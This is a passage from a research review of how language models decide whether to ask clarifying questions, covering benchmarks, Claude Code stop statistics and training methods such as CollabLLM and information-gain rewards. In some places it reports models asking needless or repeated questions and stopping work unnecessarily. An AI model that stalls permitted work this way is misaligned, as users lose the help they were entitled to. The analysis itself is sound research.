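The 25 models, released between February 2024 and August 2025, averaged 24.2%, and about half scored below 10%. The newest did far better, with GPT-5 at 77.9%, Grok 4 at 78.3% and Claude Opus 4.1 at 62.2%. Scores rose unevenly. The June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.1% and the October version 66.9%, but its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 31.4%. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, less than four months before GPT-5, scored 4.3%.

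Changes this abrupt are more likely to come from developers changing how they trained models to respond than from models gradually getting better at sensing what they don't know. Such training could have taught a model to act on uncertainty it already had, or to ask whenever a request looked like the incomplete ones in its training set. The October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet gives some support to the second possibility, because its score dropped after almost any addition to the request, such as a word limit. A word limit doesn't tell the model which city the traveller is in, and it leaves less room for a general answer, so it should make an uncertain agent more inclined to ask.

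### Free to ask and forced to ask

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests what models do when the prompt mentions asking as an option. It pairs images with instructions that contain a hidden problem, such as an order to put away "the computer" when several are on the desk. In 82 of the 654 items, the problem is an ambiguous reference like this one. In the rest, an object is missing, the image contains a contradiction or the task is impossible.

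OpenAI's o3 dealt with the hidden problem in 31% of cases and GPT-4o in 35% when the prompt said nothing about questions. Yan and colleagues then told the models that they could ask a clarifying question if they needed more information. GPT-4o asked one in 52% of cases and o3 in only 14%, and at least 97% of their questions concerned the hidden problem. When the prompt required a question every time, 95% of o3's questions and 96% of GPT-4o's concerned the problem.

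o3 could write a relevant question about nearly every item, but it usually didn't ask one when it was free to choose. Its low ask rate therefore wasn't mainly due to an inability to formulate questions. This doesn't show that o3 was uncertain when it answered instead, because a model might find a question only when told to look for one. For example, an instruction to ask something about "the computer" in a picture with three computers naturally leads to asking which one. Yan and colleagues also asked the models directly whether there were several possible referents, and o3 said yes for 98% of the 82 ambiguous items. But the correct answer was yes every time, so this result has the same weakness as the labels in the AmbigQA study.

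Requiring models to ask can also do harm. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) compares ways of handling ambiguity in conversations with a simulated user. On AmbigQA, the average conversation with no special strategy contained 0.81 wrong assumptions, 0.12 repeated questions and 0.02 irrelevant ones. A clarifying strategy cut wrong assumptions to 0.28 but raised repeated questions to 1.83 and irrelevant ones to 0.91, and accuracy fell from 63.5% to 59.8%.

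### Conversations in which most models ask

The higher figure for GPT-4.1 comes from RegretBench, a benchmark that Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) introduced in *One More Turn, Less Regret*. Each request has several possible intents, and the benchmark picks one at random as the user's. The model can question a simulated user for up to five turns before it has to commit to an intent. Its reward is 1 for the right intent and 0 for a wrong one, minus deductions for message length and unhelpful questions.

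On the factual questions, most models averaged between one and two turns. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 1.4 and found the right intent 84% of the time, while GPT-4.1 averaged 1.2 and found it 79% of the time. K2-V2, an open model, almost never asked, averaging 0.002 turns, and found the right intent 39% of the time. K2Think V2, a reasoning model, averaged 4.1 turns but found the right intent 74% of the time, less often than GPT-4.1.

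Part of the difference from the AmbigQA results comes from the choice of requests. Ta and colleagues kept only requests that were visibly ambiguous in their wording, had no reading much more likely than the others, and would get a different answer after clarification. Asking is most useful under these conditions, so an agent that weighed the value of information would ask far more often here than about ordinary search questions. The format also matters, because a model can expect a reply to its question when the conversation continues after its first message.

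Models that asked questions did not necessarily ask good ones. Ta and colleagues compare each model with a planner that knows the possible intents and chooses its questions by their expected reward. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model with the highest reward, achieved only about 44% of the planner's gain over answering immediately.

They also varied how the user replied. Qwen 3.5 Flash averaged 1.1 turns with a cooperative user, 2.0 with a vague one and 2.3 with one who gave conflicting replies. An agent that was still uncertain after a poor reply would behave this way, but so would a model that had learned to repeat its question until it got a clear answer. The results don't fit a model that asks only one question per ambiguous request.

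### People and models as builders

Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025), in *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, compared models with people using 100 recorded conversations from a building game in which an "architect" who can see the target structure tells a "builder" where to put coloured blocks. The human players asked 182 clarification questions, mostly about task details such as colour or orientation. They also asked 218 confirmation questions, such as "like that?", often after placing the blocks.

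Annotators had marked 40 places where a word or phrase could refer to more than one thing. People almost never asked about these. Many were harmless, as when an architect said "that's perfect" and it didn't matter exactly what "that" meant. But others led to mistakes. When one architect said "now the same thing on the other side", the builder went ahead, misunderstood and had to redo a large part of the structure. Given the same instruction, a model asked whether it should mirror the blocks across a particular plane.

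The human builders often guessed rather than asked, which is the better strategy when mistakes are easy to correct, because asking then gains little. Placing a few blocks takes seconds, and the architect can see at once if they are wrong.

Madge and colleagues told the models that they must include a question if an instruction was potentially unclear, and the required reply format had a field for one. Even so, the best model, Llama 3.3 70B, asked about the ambiguity in only 5 of the 16 cases that involved a place or object in the game world. People asked in none of them, but this does not show that models are more inclined than people to ask about ambiguous references, because the models were told to ask. The models also never acted first and then checked, as people did.

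### Whether reasoning produces more questions

Madge and colleagues suggest that models ask more when they reason before replying. Llama 2 13B asked 276 questions with the ordinary prompt, 303 when told to think step by step and 327 when the prompt also contained a worked example. DeepSeek-R1 8B, which its developers trained to reason, asked 354.

The evidence for this is weaker than the totals suggest. The worked example ends with a builder asking which of three blue blocks the architect means, so the model could have copied the question rather than the reasoning. Llama 3.3 70B asked the most questions, 383. Madge and colleagues count it among the newer, reasoning-oriented models, but Meta released it as an ordinary instruction-following model, and it is much larger than the others. The rise from 276 to 303 is therefore the cleanest comparison.

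Other tests give mixed results on whether reasoning makes models ask more or less often. In the image tasks, o3, a reasoning model, asked about a quarter as often as GPT-4o, which is not one. When Yan and colleagues told GPT-4o to think step by step, its reasoning mentioned the hidden problem in 41% of cases, but its final answer did so in only 18%, about half the rate without that instruction. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-mini rarely asked when its reasoning effort was set above low. In *HumanAgencyBench*, o3 scored 4.3%, while GPT-4.1, released the same week, scored 35.3%. However, GPT-5 scored slightly higher with extended thinking than without it.

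RegretBench offers the fairest comparison because it tests each of three models with reasoning on and off. With reasoning on, the number of turns fell slightly for Grok 4.1 Fast (from 1.39 to 1.15) and DeepSeek V4 Flash (from 1.16 to 1.06), but rose slightly for Qwen 3.5 Flash (from 0.96 to 1.07).

Differences between the tasks may explain some of the disagreement. A builder must supply a colour and three coordinates for every block, so working through an instruction step by step reveals any missing value. A factual question has no such list of required values, so more thought about who played Annie may bring the best-known film to mind, and the model then answers for that one. If this is right, reasoning should lead models to ask more questions in tasks that need a complete specification, but have little effect or reduce questions in tasks where a good guess is available. None of these studies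 tested this directly, and training may matter more than reasoning.

### Questions during real work

All of these tests used requests that researchers had chosen or written. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers real users, in about 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent, from late 2025 and early 2026. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Users also interrupted it more often as tasks became more complex, but that rate rose more slowly, and at higher complexity Claude Code paused to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it.

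Anthropic takes Claude's extra stops on complex tasks as a sign that the model has "some calibration about its own uncertainty". It also warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features may affect the figures. In Plan Mode, for example, Claude presents a plan for approval before it starts work. If people use Plan Mode mainly for large projects, some of the extra stops come from the software around the model.

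The reasons for stopping are more informative than the total. In a sample of 500,000 completed turns, which Claude itself sorted into categories, these were the most common:

| Why Claude stopped | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request credentials or access | 12% |
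| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Only 13% of Claude's stops were clearly about what the request meant. When Claude asked for a password or a test result, it lacked something it needed, but that doesn't show that it doubted what the user wanted. Choices between approaches are harder to classify. Asking which database to use can reveal a preference the user already had, but a user who has never thought about databases has no preference for Claude to be uncertain about.

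The shares combine tasks of every complexity, so they don't show which kind of stop became more common on harder tasks. Suppose Claude stopped 10 times per 100 turns on simple tasks, including 1.3 times over a vague request, and 20 times on complex ones. Complex programming tasks involve more choices between approaches, so those choices could account for all ten extra stops, with questions about vague requests still at 1.3 per 100 turns. The doubling is therefore weak evidence that Claude's uncertainty about what users want rises with complexity.

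People's reasons for interrupting Claude give a rough idea of the questions it failed to ask. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Claude could presumably have obtained some of that context by asking, though correcting a simple programming error does not reveal what the user wants.

### Why a model would learn to guess

Laidlaw and colleagues gave the usual explanation for guessing, which is that raters in RLHF compare single replies rather than whole conversations. Su and Cardie blame the same kind of training for the gap between the labels and the questions in their study. If raters reward replies that seem helpful, they argue, a model learns not to reveal that it has noticed an ambiguity.

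A simple calculation shows how strong this pressure could be. Suppose a request has two readings, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and a rater has one of them in mind. The rater compares a clarifying question with an answer to the more likely reading, and prefers the answer if it fits the reading in mind and the question otherwise. Raters would then prefer the answer in 70% of comparisons, even though asking would be worth 0.9 over the whole conversation and answering 0.7, as in the numerical example of the decision rule. The more likely of two readings is right at least half the time, so raters would never prefer the question in a majority of comparisons, however uncertain the model is. A model that learned to produce whichever reply raters usually prefer would answer every request of this kind.

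The result changes when a request has many plausible readings. If the traveller could be in any of ten cities with equal probability, a recommendation for one city would suit the rater one time in ten, and the rater would prefer the question the other nine times. Training on ratings of single replies should therefore lead models to guess when a request has two plausible readings and to ask when no guess is likely to be right. This pattern resembles the contrast between the AmbigQA results and the high scores of recent models in *HumanAgencyBench*. It doesn't explain why so many older models, which developers also trained on human ratings, answered the traveller without asking. Raters may have preferred general advice about finding local food to a question, or may not have noticed that the city was missing.

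This account of guessing is plausible, but none of these studies tests it. A direct test would train one copy of a model on ratings of single replies and another on ratings of whole conversations, then compare how often they ask. Researchers have begun to collect preferences after simulated later turns. Another possible cause is reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. These problems are complete as stated and only the answer is scored, so a clarifying question gets no reward. The very low scores of o3, o3-mini and o4-mini in *HumanAgencyBench* are consistent with this explanation, but GPT-5's high score with extended thinking shows that a reasoning model can still ask often.

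### Written rules about asking

Developers also decide when their models should ask. Anthropic writes in *trustworthy agents* that it builds training scenarios around ambiguous situations and reinforces Claude's choice to pause instead of assuming. Claude's constitution, which Anthropic uses in training, favours "raising concerns, seeking clarification, or declining to proceed" over acting on assumptions. Anthropic wants Claude to look up what it can find for itself and to ask about preferences and intentions that only the user can settle, since an agent that keeps stopping loses most of its usefulness.

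Whoever deploys a model can add further rules. Anthropic gives the example of an expenses agent whose instructions tell it not to submit a claim until the user confirms. This agent will ask "Shall I submit this?" even when the user's wishes are obvious.

Sturgeon and colleagues measured how much general instructions affect whether models ask clarifying questions, using nine models from 2026. One system prompt told the models to support the user's autonomy, and the other told them to be direct and avoid unnecessary "follow-up questions". Scores for asking were on average 13 points higher under the first prompt. The difference was 22 points for Claude Opus 4.8 and 5 points for GPT-5.6 Luna. A small difference could mean that instructions don't easily change a model's habits, or that the model already asks so rarely that telling it to ask less has little effect.

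Rules like these make ask rates hard to compare between models. If a request has two possible readings, with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, and the first answer is final, an agent with a penalty of 0.1 for asking will ask and one with a penalty of 0.4 will guess, even though both hold the same belief. Training a model to pause more readily is like lowering the penalty. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rise from 1.1% to 66.9% in four months could have happened this way, with no change in how uncertain the model was about what users wanted.

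The rules also make a question less informative, since a model whose developers reward it for pausing in ambiguous situations may have learned only to recognise such situations. Anthropic's study of Claude Code presents the doubling of questions on complex tasks as a sign of calibration, and its later guidance cites roughly the same doubling as a sign that the training works. Both could be right, but Claude might also have learned that developers reward pausing on long, complicated jobs. Researchers could test this by giving Claude long tasks with complete instructions and short tasks with one crucial detail missing. If Claude asked more about the long tasks, complexity would be a better explanation for its questions than doubt about what the user wanted.

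## Training on the outcome of the whole conversation

A clarifying question doesn't complete the user's task, so a reward that scores each reply separately gives it no credit. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a user who wants a function that splits a text file into words using NLTK, a Python library. One assistant wrote the code at once, but the code also removed punctuation and common words, which the user hadn't requested. Another asked which tool the user preferred for splitting the text and how to handle errors. A language model judging helpfulness scored the code higher because it looked more complete. A test of correctness gave both replies zero, since the code was wrong and the question contained no code. When Wu and colleagues simulated the next two or three turns before scoring, the question scored much higher than the code.

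The remedy is to score a reply by how the conversation turns out. In the earlier example of two readings with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, a question scores 0.9 and a guess scores 0.7. The difference of 0.2 is the value of information minus the penalty for asking, so training on these scores can teach a model to ask when asking is the better choice under the decision rule.

The model doesn't have to do that calculation, however, because the training program is given what the user wants, runs the conversation to its end and checks whether the question helped. The model only has to learn when a question is likely to help, and it could learn that from the wording of the request.

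### Learning from conversations that end well

Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024), in *STaR-GATE*, had a small open-weight model, Mistral-7B, practise on everyday requests, such as how to prepare for a job interview. Each round of training went as follows:

1. GPT-4 read a request together with a description of an invented person and wrote an ideal answer for that person.
2. Mistral-7B saw only the request and questioned another model that played the person. It held ten such conversations for each pair of request and person, with up to three turns each.
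3. The researchers kept the conversation that made GPT-4's answer most probable according to the original Mistral-7B.
4. They trained the original model on the questions in these conversations and on the answers that the current model gave after them.

After two rounds of training, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to the original's on 72% of test tasks. Better questions explain only part of this. When the original model wrote the answers after the trained model's questions, it won at most 57% of comparisons, and after a third round it won only half. Andukuri and colleagues think the original model had never learned to use what a conversation revealed. If so, much of the gain came from using the replies better.

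STaR-GATE treats every request as a reason to ask a question, even one about the advantages and disadvantages of leasing a car, and has no penalty for asking. It therefore has no separate ask rates for ambiguous and clear requests. Andukuri and colleagues included answers in the training because they knew that a model trained to ask good questions might lose the ability to answer and always ask. When they trained on the questions alone, the model did lose that ability, and its win rate fell. So rewarding the outcome of a conversation can produce useful questions without teaching a model when to stop asking them.

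### Preferences formed after the user replies

Preference training can also teach a model whether to ask, provided that people wait to see where a question leads. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, consider several people who type the same words but want different answers, such as a question about football from people who mean different sports. Each person replies to the model's clarifying question and sees its final answer. If there are k people, the question's score is

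(1/k) × (number of people who get the answer they wanted).

A direct answer is scored the same way, except that everyone receives the same answer. With two people who mean different sports, a direct answer can score at most 1/2, while a good question can score 1. If everyone means the same thing, both score 1, and training favors the direct answer. The model therefore learns to prefer a question only when it scores higher than a direct answer, even slightly, as though asking carried a tiny penalty.

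Scoring a reply across all the readings matters as much as looking ahead. Suppose each training example had only one intended reading, drawn with the earlier probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. In 70% of examples, the guess would be right and score 1, while the question would score 0.9. A method that recorded only which reply scored higher would still teach the model to guess, even though it scored whole conversations. If the method averages over the readings before comparing the replies, the question scores higher.

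This score also depends on what the model has learned. For example, a model that has learned about only the 2016 film of *The Jungle Book* will satisfy half of the people who ask who voiced the snake, with or without a clarifying question, so the tie rule favours answering. Labels based on outcomes are thus closer to the value of information than annotators' labels are, because they reflect whether a question would help this particular model.

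Zhang, Knox and Choi simulated the people, using the different answers that annotators had given to real search questions. They tested three small models on 1,960 questions from AmbigQA, 1,172 of them ambiguous. Training on these preferences improved the F1 score of the final answers, which penalises both wrong and missing answers, by 4% to 5% over training on ordinary preferences. When the models could choose whether to ask, they made that choice 3% more accurately. This is modest evidence that models can learn from outcomes when to ask as well as what to ask.

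### CollabLLM

Wu and colleagues extended the idea to long tasks, such as writing a document. Let h be the conversation so far, m the assistant's next reply, g the user's goal and f the rest of the conversation. They define the multi-turn reward of the reply as

MR(m | h, g) = E_f [ R(h, m, f | g) ],

which is the average score of the whole conversation over the ways it might continue. The score of a conversation t is

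R(t | g) = S(t, g) − min(λ × tokens in t, 1) + J(t).

S measures the final result, for example by whether the code passes its tests. The middle term penalizes length, counted in tokens, the pieces of words that language models process. J is a score from 0 to 1 that another language model gives for qualities such as engagement. The average was estimated from three continuations of up to two turns each, with GPT-4o-mini playing the user.

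The length penalty often favours asking. For code and mathematics, λ was 0.0005, so a 40-token question and a 20-token reply would lower the score by 0.03, while a useless 400-token draft would lower it by 0.2. J may favour questions more directly. Wu and colleagues' published instructions for judging interactivity give the top mark to an assistant that "asks all relevant questions". If the training used the same standard, the model earned some credit for asking, whether or not the result improved.

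Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to help a simulated user write an article, write a program or solve a hard mathematics problem. They compared the final version of the trained model, CollabLLM, with the original model under a prompt that encouraged it to ask questions. The training changed how the model conversed much more than what it produced. CollabLLM passed tests on 13.0% of programs, compared with 11.0% for the prompted model, and solved 16.5% of the mathematics problems, compared with 12.5%. On a scale of 0 to 100, its articles scored 36.8 for similarity to the target, compared with 35.0, while its interactivity score on that task was 92, compared with 62.

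To see whether the habit carried over to other tasks, the researchers gave the version of CollabLLM trained on programming a set of questions about stories. In one story, a child visits the zoo with grandparents and later goes home. The question "Where did they go when they left?" might be about leaving the zoo or about the grandparents leaving the child. CollabLLM asked for clarification on 52.8% of ambiguous questions and 27.7% of clear ones. The original Llama model asked on 16.3% and 9.6%, and GPT-4o on 15.4% and 4.4%. The gap between the two rates was about 25 points for CollabLLM, 7 for the original model and 11 for GPT-4o.

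Selectivity can rise just because a model asks more readily, as it did for the copies of GPT-3 trained on different mixes of labels. Signal detection theory can separate this readiness from the ability to tell ambiguous questions from clear ones. It assumes that a model asks for clarification when a noisy signal of ambiguity crosses a threshold. Under the standard form of the theory, if the original Llama had only lowered its threshold until it asked for clarification on about 53% of ambiguous questions, as CollabLLM did, it would also have asked on about 40% of clear ones. CollabLLM asked on about 28%, so the training improved its ability to tell the two kinds apart. GPT-4o, with its threshold lowered to match the same 53%, would have asked on about 27%. By this estimate, the training brought a small model up to about GPT-4o's level of discrimination and made it much readier to ask.

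This is evidence against a cue specific to programming, since stories look very different from requests for code. It doesn't rule out a more general cue, such as a pronoun with two possible referents.

In the human study, 201 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk each wrote a short document with one of three assistants. Those who used CollabLLM were 17.6% more satisfied than those who used the original model and took 10.4% less time. They rated their documents 8.5 out of 10 on average, and 56.9% gave a rating of 9 or more, compared with 39.3% of those who used the original. They also took 15.6% less time than people who used the original model with a prompt to ask questions. Questions were especially useful in this study because participants had to exchange at least eight messages with the assistant and share their notes gradually, so nearly every conversation started with an underspecified request.

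One participant liked that CollabLLM made you "think of things you never thought of". Such a question may help the user form a preference, but it can't reveal one they already had. Another participant complained of being asked "to repeat information I had already given it". An agent that had updated its beliefs after the first reply would have had little reason to ask again, though an 8-billion-parameter model may have lost track of a long conversation.

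### Giving the model a price for questions

Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, made the cost of asking part of the model's input. They rewarded each conversation with

R = accuracy − α × (number of questions) − β × (words in the final answer),

where accuracy runs from 0 to 100 and the prompt states α and β. The assistant could ask at most one question, and its final reply could cover one reading or several. During training, α was 0, 2 or 20.

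One copy of Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model from Google, played a user who knew the intended reading, and another copy played the assistant. For each request and pair of costs, Berant and colleagues sampled many conversations and found the sequence of actions with the best average reward across all readings. They then trained the assistant on the best conversations that followed that sequence. Averaging over readings keeps lucky guesses from teaching the model to guess, as in the method of Zhang, Knox and Choi.

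The trained model asked less often as the penalty for asking rose. On AmbigQA, it asked in 54.8% of conversations when there was no penalty, 42.7% when the penalty was 2 and 18.3% when it was 20. At penalties between these values, which never appeared in training, its ask rates also fell in between. Before training, Gemma asked more often when the prompt gave a higher penalty. Gemini 2.5 Flash did too, and its ask rate rose from 23.6% to 49.6%, but the newer Gemini 3 Flash's rate fell from 33.9% to 22.4%.

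This rules out a fixed habit of asking about certain wording, because that would produce the same ask rate at every value of α. A habit with an adjustable threshold would still fit. The model could rate how closely each request resembles the ambiguous ones from training and ask if the rating exceeds a threshold that rises with α. If the threshold rises smoothly, it would also cover values of α between those used in training.

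Looking at which questions disappear is more informative. An agent that weighs the value of information should drop a question at a penalty of 20 if the answer would add less than 20 points of accuracy, and keep it otherwise. Berant and colleagues estimated the best action for each request at penalties of 0 and 20, then checked whether the model switched between asking and not asking on the same requests where the best action did. On AmbigQA, it made 45% of the switches it should have made, and 49% of the switches it did make were right. On PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial documents and tables, the figures were 62% and 58%. For untrained Gemma, told to reason about the reward before acting, they were 29% and 43% on AmbigQA but only 3% and 21% on PACIFIC. The training therefore taught more than a general reluctance to ask when the penalty is high, but many individual choices were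 still wrong. Some of the mismatch could be noise, because the researchers estimated the best actions from samples.

Averaged over all penalty levels, the trained model asked on 40.3% of ambiguous and 26.5% of clear AmbigQA questions, and on 42.9% of ambiguous and 20.6% of clear PACIFIC questions. Asking about a clear request was not always a mistake, since a third of the conversations had no penalty for asking. Berant and colleagues don't report ask rates for ambiguous and clear requests at each penalty level, which would show whether needless questions disappear first as the penalty rises.

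Their results also show why asking about an ambiguous request may not be worthwhile. When they forced untrained Gemma to ask a clarifying question every time, its accuracy on ambiguous AmbigQA questions rose only from 14.3 to 16.3, probably because it often couldn't answer the question under any interpretation. On ambiguous PACIFIC questions, where the assistant could find the answer in the documents, accuracy rose from 52.3 to 62.7. With a penalty of 2 points for asking, the gain would only just offset the penalty on AmbigQA but would clearly exceed it on PACIFIC.

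### Recovering what the request left out

Two studies from 2026 start with a complete request and hide part of it, so the researchers know exactly what is missing. Pranav M R and colleagues hid up to 15 facts from each description of a photograph and rewarded their assistant for the share of those facts that appeared in its final description. The trained assistant recovered 78.2% of the hidden facts when it could ask one question per fact, compared with 27.7% for the untrained one. Without questions, the trained assistant recovered 13.6% and the untrained one 14.8%. Training had not made the model better at guessing what a photograph contains, so the gain came from the conversation.

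Every request in this training lacked something, and the rules fixed the number of questions, so the model never had to learn whether to ask. The study doesn't report how often the model asked about clear requests. When the researchers later let the trained assistants decide when to stop, they mostly stopped too early and recovered 7 to 13 points less. The researchers also trained a version with simulated users who could break off at any time. With impatient users, that version recovered 65.9% of the hidden facts, slightly less than the 69.1% for the version trained with patient users, even though an agent that expects interruptions should learn to ask its most productive questions first.

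In their human study, each participant tried to reproduce six photographs, three of them with the trained assistant. Participants answered 2.81 questions per photograph with the trained assistant and 4.90 with the original, and took 440 seconds instead of 534. With the trained assistant, the conversation also improved the generated image's similarity to the photograph about twice as much. The trained assistant kept asking questions until the participant ended the conversation or reached the limit of 15, so the lower number of questions isn't evidence that it judged better when to stop. Its questions were about 21 words longer, and the average conversation was 267 words long, compared with 195 for the original.

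Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, used 4,930 complete requests that people sent to a commercial assistant. Their example is a request to summarise an article in five bullet points focused on its economic implications. Replacing "summarize" with "work on" hides the goal, and cutting the request to "Help me work on this article" hides the details too. They trained Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model, with a reward based on how well the final answer would cover the user's needs, plus a bonus for the information each question obtained.

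The trained model asked clarifying questions on 88.4% of requests with a hidden goal, 91.2% of those that also lacked details and 5.2% of complete requests. Before training, all three rates were 2% or less. A prompt that encouraged questions raised those rates to 38.4%, 47.2% and 42.8%, so the model asked more often but hardly more selectively.

Training raised the scores of the model's answers even when it rarely asked questions. On complete requests, where it seldom asked, the score for covering the user's needs rose from 0.58 to 0.74. The score rose about as much on requests with a hidden goal, from 0.49 to 0.64, so learning to write higher-scoring answers could alone explain that gain. On requests that were also missing details, the score rose more, from 0.38 to 0.67, so the questions probably helped there.

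The selectivity largely disappeared on AmbigQA, which was not part of the training. Qwen asked for clarification on 16.3% of ambiguous questions, and Gemma3-27B, trained the same way, did so on 34.4%. Zhang, Bao and colleagues don't report how often the models asked on clear questions, but their F1 scores allow an estimate. If about 60% of the questions are ambiguous, as in the test set of Zhang, Knox and Choi, Qwen asked on roughly 11% of clear questions and Gemma on 29%. Selectivity would then be about 5 percentage points for both models, compared with more than 80 on the requests the researchers had made vague.

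They also tested CollabLLM on their vague requests. It asked for clarification on 3.2% of those with a hidden goal and 4.4% of those that also lacked details, although it had done so on about half of the ambiguous questions about stories. A general ability to notice unclear intent should have carried over better. The instructions may explain part of the difference. The system prompt that Wu and colleagues published includes an instruction to always seek clarification when a message is unclear, while the standard prompt in the later test only included an instruction to be helpful.

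This table collects the ask rates before and after training where both kinds of request have one.

| Training | Test requests | Ambiguous or incomplete (%) | Clear (%) | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Questions about stories | 16.3 → 52.8 | 9.6 → 27.7 | 7 → 25 |
| Berant and colleagues | AmbigQA | 66.8 → 40.3 | 64.8 → 26.5 | 2 → 14 |
| Berant and colleagues | PACIFIC | 18.0 → 42.9 | 4.8 → 20.6 | 13 → 22 |
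| Zhang, Bao and colleagues | Goal hidden | 1.6 → 88.4 | 1.6 → 5.2 | 0 → 83 |
| Zhang, Bao and colleagues | Goal and details hidden | 2.0 → 91.2 | 1.6 → 5.2 | 0 → 86 |

Selectivity rose every time, even on AmbigQA, where Berant and colleagues' training made the model ask less often. Its questions therefore became more closely tied to some feature of the requests, which could be how much doubt they leave about what the user wants or their surface form.

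### Two policies with the same reward

Suppose a model learns to write toasts. Half of the training requests are short, such as "Write a toast for Friday's dinner", and the dinner is equally likely to be for a wedding or a retirement. The other half are long and name the occasion. The model gets a reward of 1 for the right toast and 0 for the wrong one, and asking a question lowers the reward by 0.1.

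A model that tracks its belief asks about the short requests, earning 0.9, and answers the long ones, earning 1, for an average of 0.95. A model that asks whenever a request is short also averages 0.95, because it responds the same way to every request in training. The training discourages always answering, which would earn 0.75, and always asking, which would earn 0.9, but it can't favour tracking belief over going by length.

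They come apart only on requests that the training left out:

| Request | Belief-tracking model | Length-based model |
|---|---|---|
| Short, occasion unknown | Asks, 0.9 | Asks, 0.9 |
| Long, occasion named | Answers, 1 | Answers, 1 |
| Short, with an invitation that names the occasion | Answers, 1 | Asks, 0.9 |
| Long, with tone and guests but no occasion | Asks, 0.9 | Guesses, 0.5 |

A defender of these methods can reply that real training data are more varied than this. If one request in ten came from the last two rows, in equal numbers, the length-based model would average 0.925 and the belief-tracking model would still average 0.95, so training would slightly favour belief tracking. Most of the difference would come from the long requests without an occasion, because a needless question lowers the score by only 0.1.

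Varying the penalty for asking a question is not enough to distinguish a belief-tracking model from one that relies on the length of the request. If the penalty is 0.6, the belief-tracking model guesses on short requests, because guessing earns 0.5 on average and asking earns 0.4. A length-based model can match this by learning to ask about short requests only when the penalty is below 0.5. The degree of doubt has to vary as well. Suppose a calendar attached to some of the short requests makes a wedding 80% likely. At a penalty of 0.3, asking earns 0.7, which is better than a guess at even odds but worse than a guess that is right 80% of the time. A model that uses only length and the penalty treats both cases alike and loses reward on one of them. To do as well as the belief-tracking model, it has to use the probability of each reading, and then it is no longer relying on length.

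### How much variety the studies provide

STaR-GATE and the photograph study provide almost none of this variety, since every training request calls for questions. CollabLLM provides a little. It instructs its simulated user to begin with "vague or incomplete demands", so nearly every conversation starts with something missing. Once the user has supplied the missing information, further questions only add length. A model could learn from this to keep track of what it still doesn't know, or it could simply learn to ask questions early in a conversation and answer later.

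*Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* includes both complete and incomplete requests, but the rewriting that removes information also removes precise verbs and details. Vague wording and missing information therefore occur together throughout its training set, much like length and doubt in the toast example. If the model learned to ask when the wording is vague, its selectivity would fall on AmbigQA, as it did, because the ambiguous questions there look as complete as the clear ones. Missing knowledge could also explain the fall, which weakens this evidence. A model that doesn't know of a second film called *Annie* has no reason to ask which one the user means.

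The studies by Zhang, Knox and Choi and by Berant and colleagues come closest to separating uncertainty about what the user wants from other cues for asking a question. In AmbigQA, real search questions with one reading often have the same form as those with several. In PACIFIC, the same question can be ambiguous with one table and clear with another, and "How about 2018?" is clear if the previous question named the amount. Berant and colleagues also vary the penalty for asking. But neither study varies how likely each reading is, because both count every annotated reading of a request as equally likely. A network could therefore earn the full reward by learning how many readings a request has and whether it can answer them, without representing that one reading is more likely than another.

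## Training on information gain and on ambiguity labels

Scoring only the finished conversation gives a good question no credit if the model misuses the reply. Several research groups therefore reward the question itself, based on how much the user's reply narrows down what the user wants. Others reward a model for asking about requests that annotators have marked as ambiguous, and some combine the two. A model can receive a reward for reducing uncertainty whether or not it was uncertain when it wrote the question, so this reward may not produce questions driven by the model's uncertainty, even though it looks like the most direct way to do so.

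### A reward for making the goal more probable

In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a clarifier, a small model that asks questions on behalf of a customer-service agent. The agent works in τ-Bench, a simulated shop and airline where it uses software tools to look up and change orders while talking to a simulated customer. After each tool call, the clarifier reads the conversation and either stays silent or asks the customer one question.

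Let h be the conversation so far, q the question, y the customer's reply and g the customer's true goal, which the training program has as a written description. The reward is

R = log P(g | h, q, y) − log P(g | h).

The clarifier's own network supplies both probabilities. The program runs the true description through the network, first without the exchange and then with it, and records the probability assigned to each successive token. Deng and colleagues divide the result by the number of tokens so that a long description doesn't get a larger reward than a short one. The reward is zero if the clarifier asks nothing.

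Bayes' rule shows what this rewards. The customer has the goal before hearing the question, so asking doesn't by itself change the goal's probability, and

P(g | h, q, y) = P(y | g, h, q) × P(g | h) / P(y | h, q).

Putting this into the reward cancels P(g | h). Before the division by length, that leaves

R = log P(y | g, h, q) − log P(y | h, q).

The first term measures how probable the reply is from a customer with this goal, and the second measures how probable it is from any customer who might have had this conversation. A question therefore gets a high reward when it leads to a reply that few customers with other goals would give. Suppose a customer has one of eight equally likely goals, four exchanges and four refunds, and the clarifier asks whether they want an exchange or a refund. The reply has probability 1 given the true goal and 1/2 overall, so the reward is log 1 − log ½ = 0.69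 nats. (A nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.) The average of R over all goals and replies is the expected information gain, which other systems compute while talking to a user.

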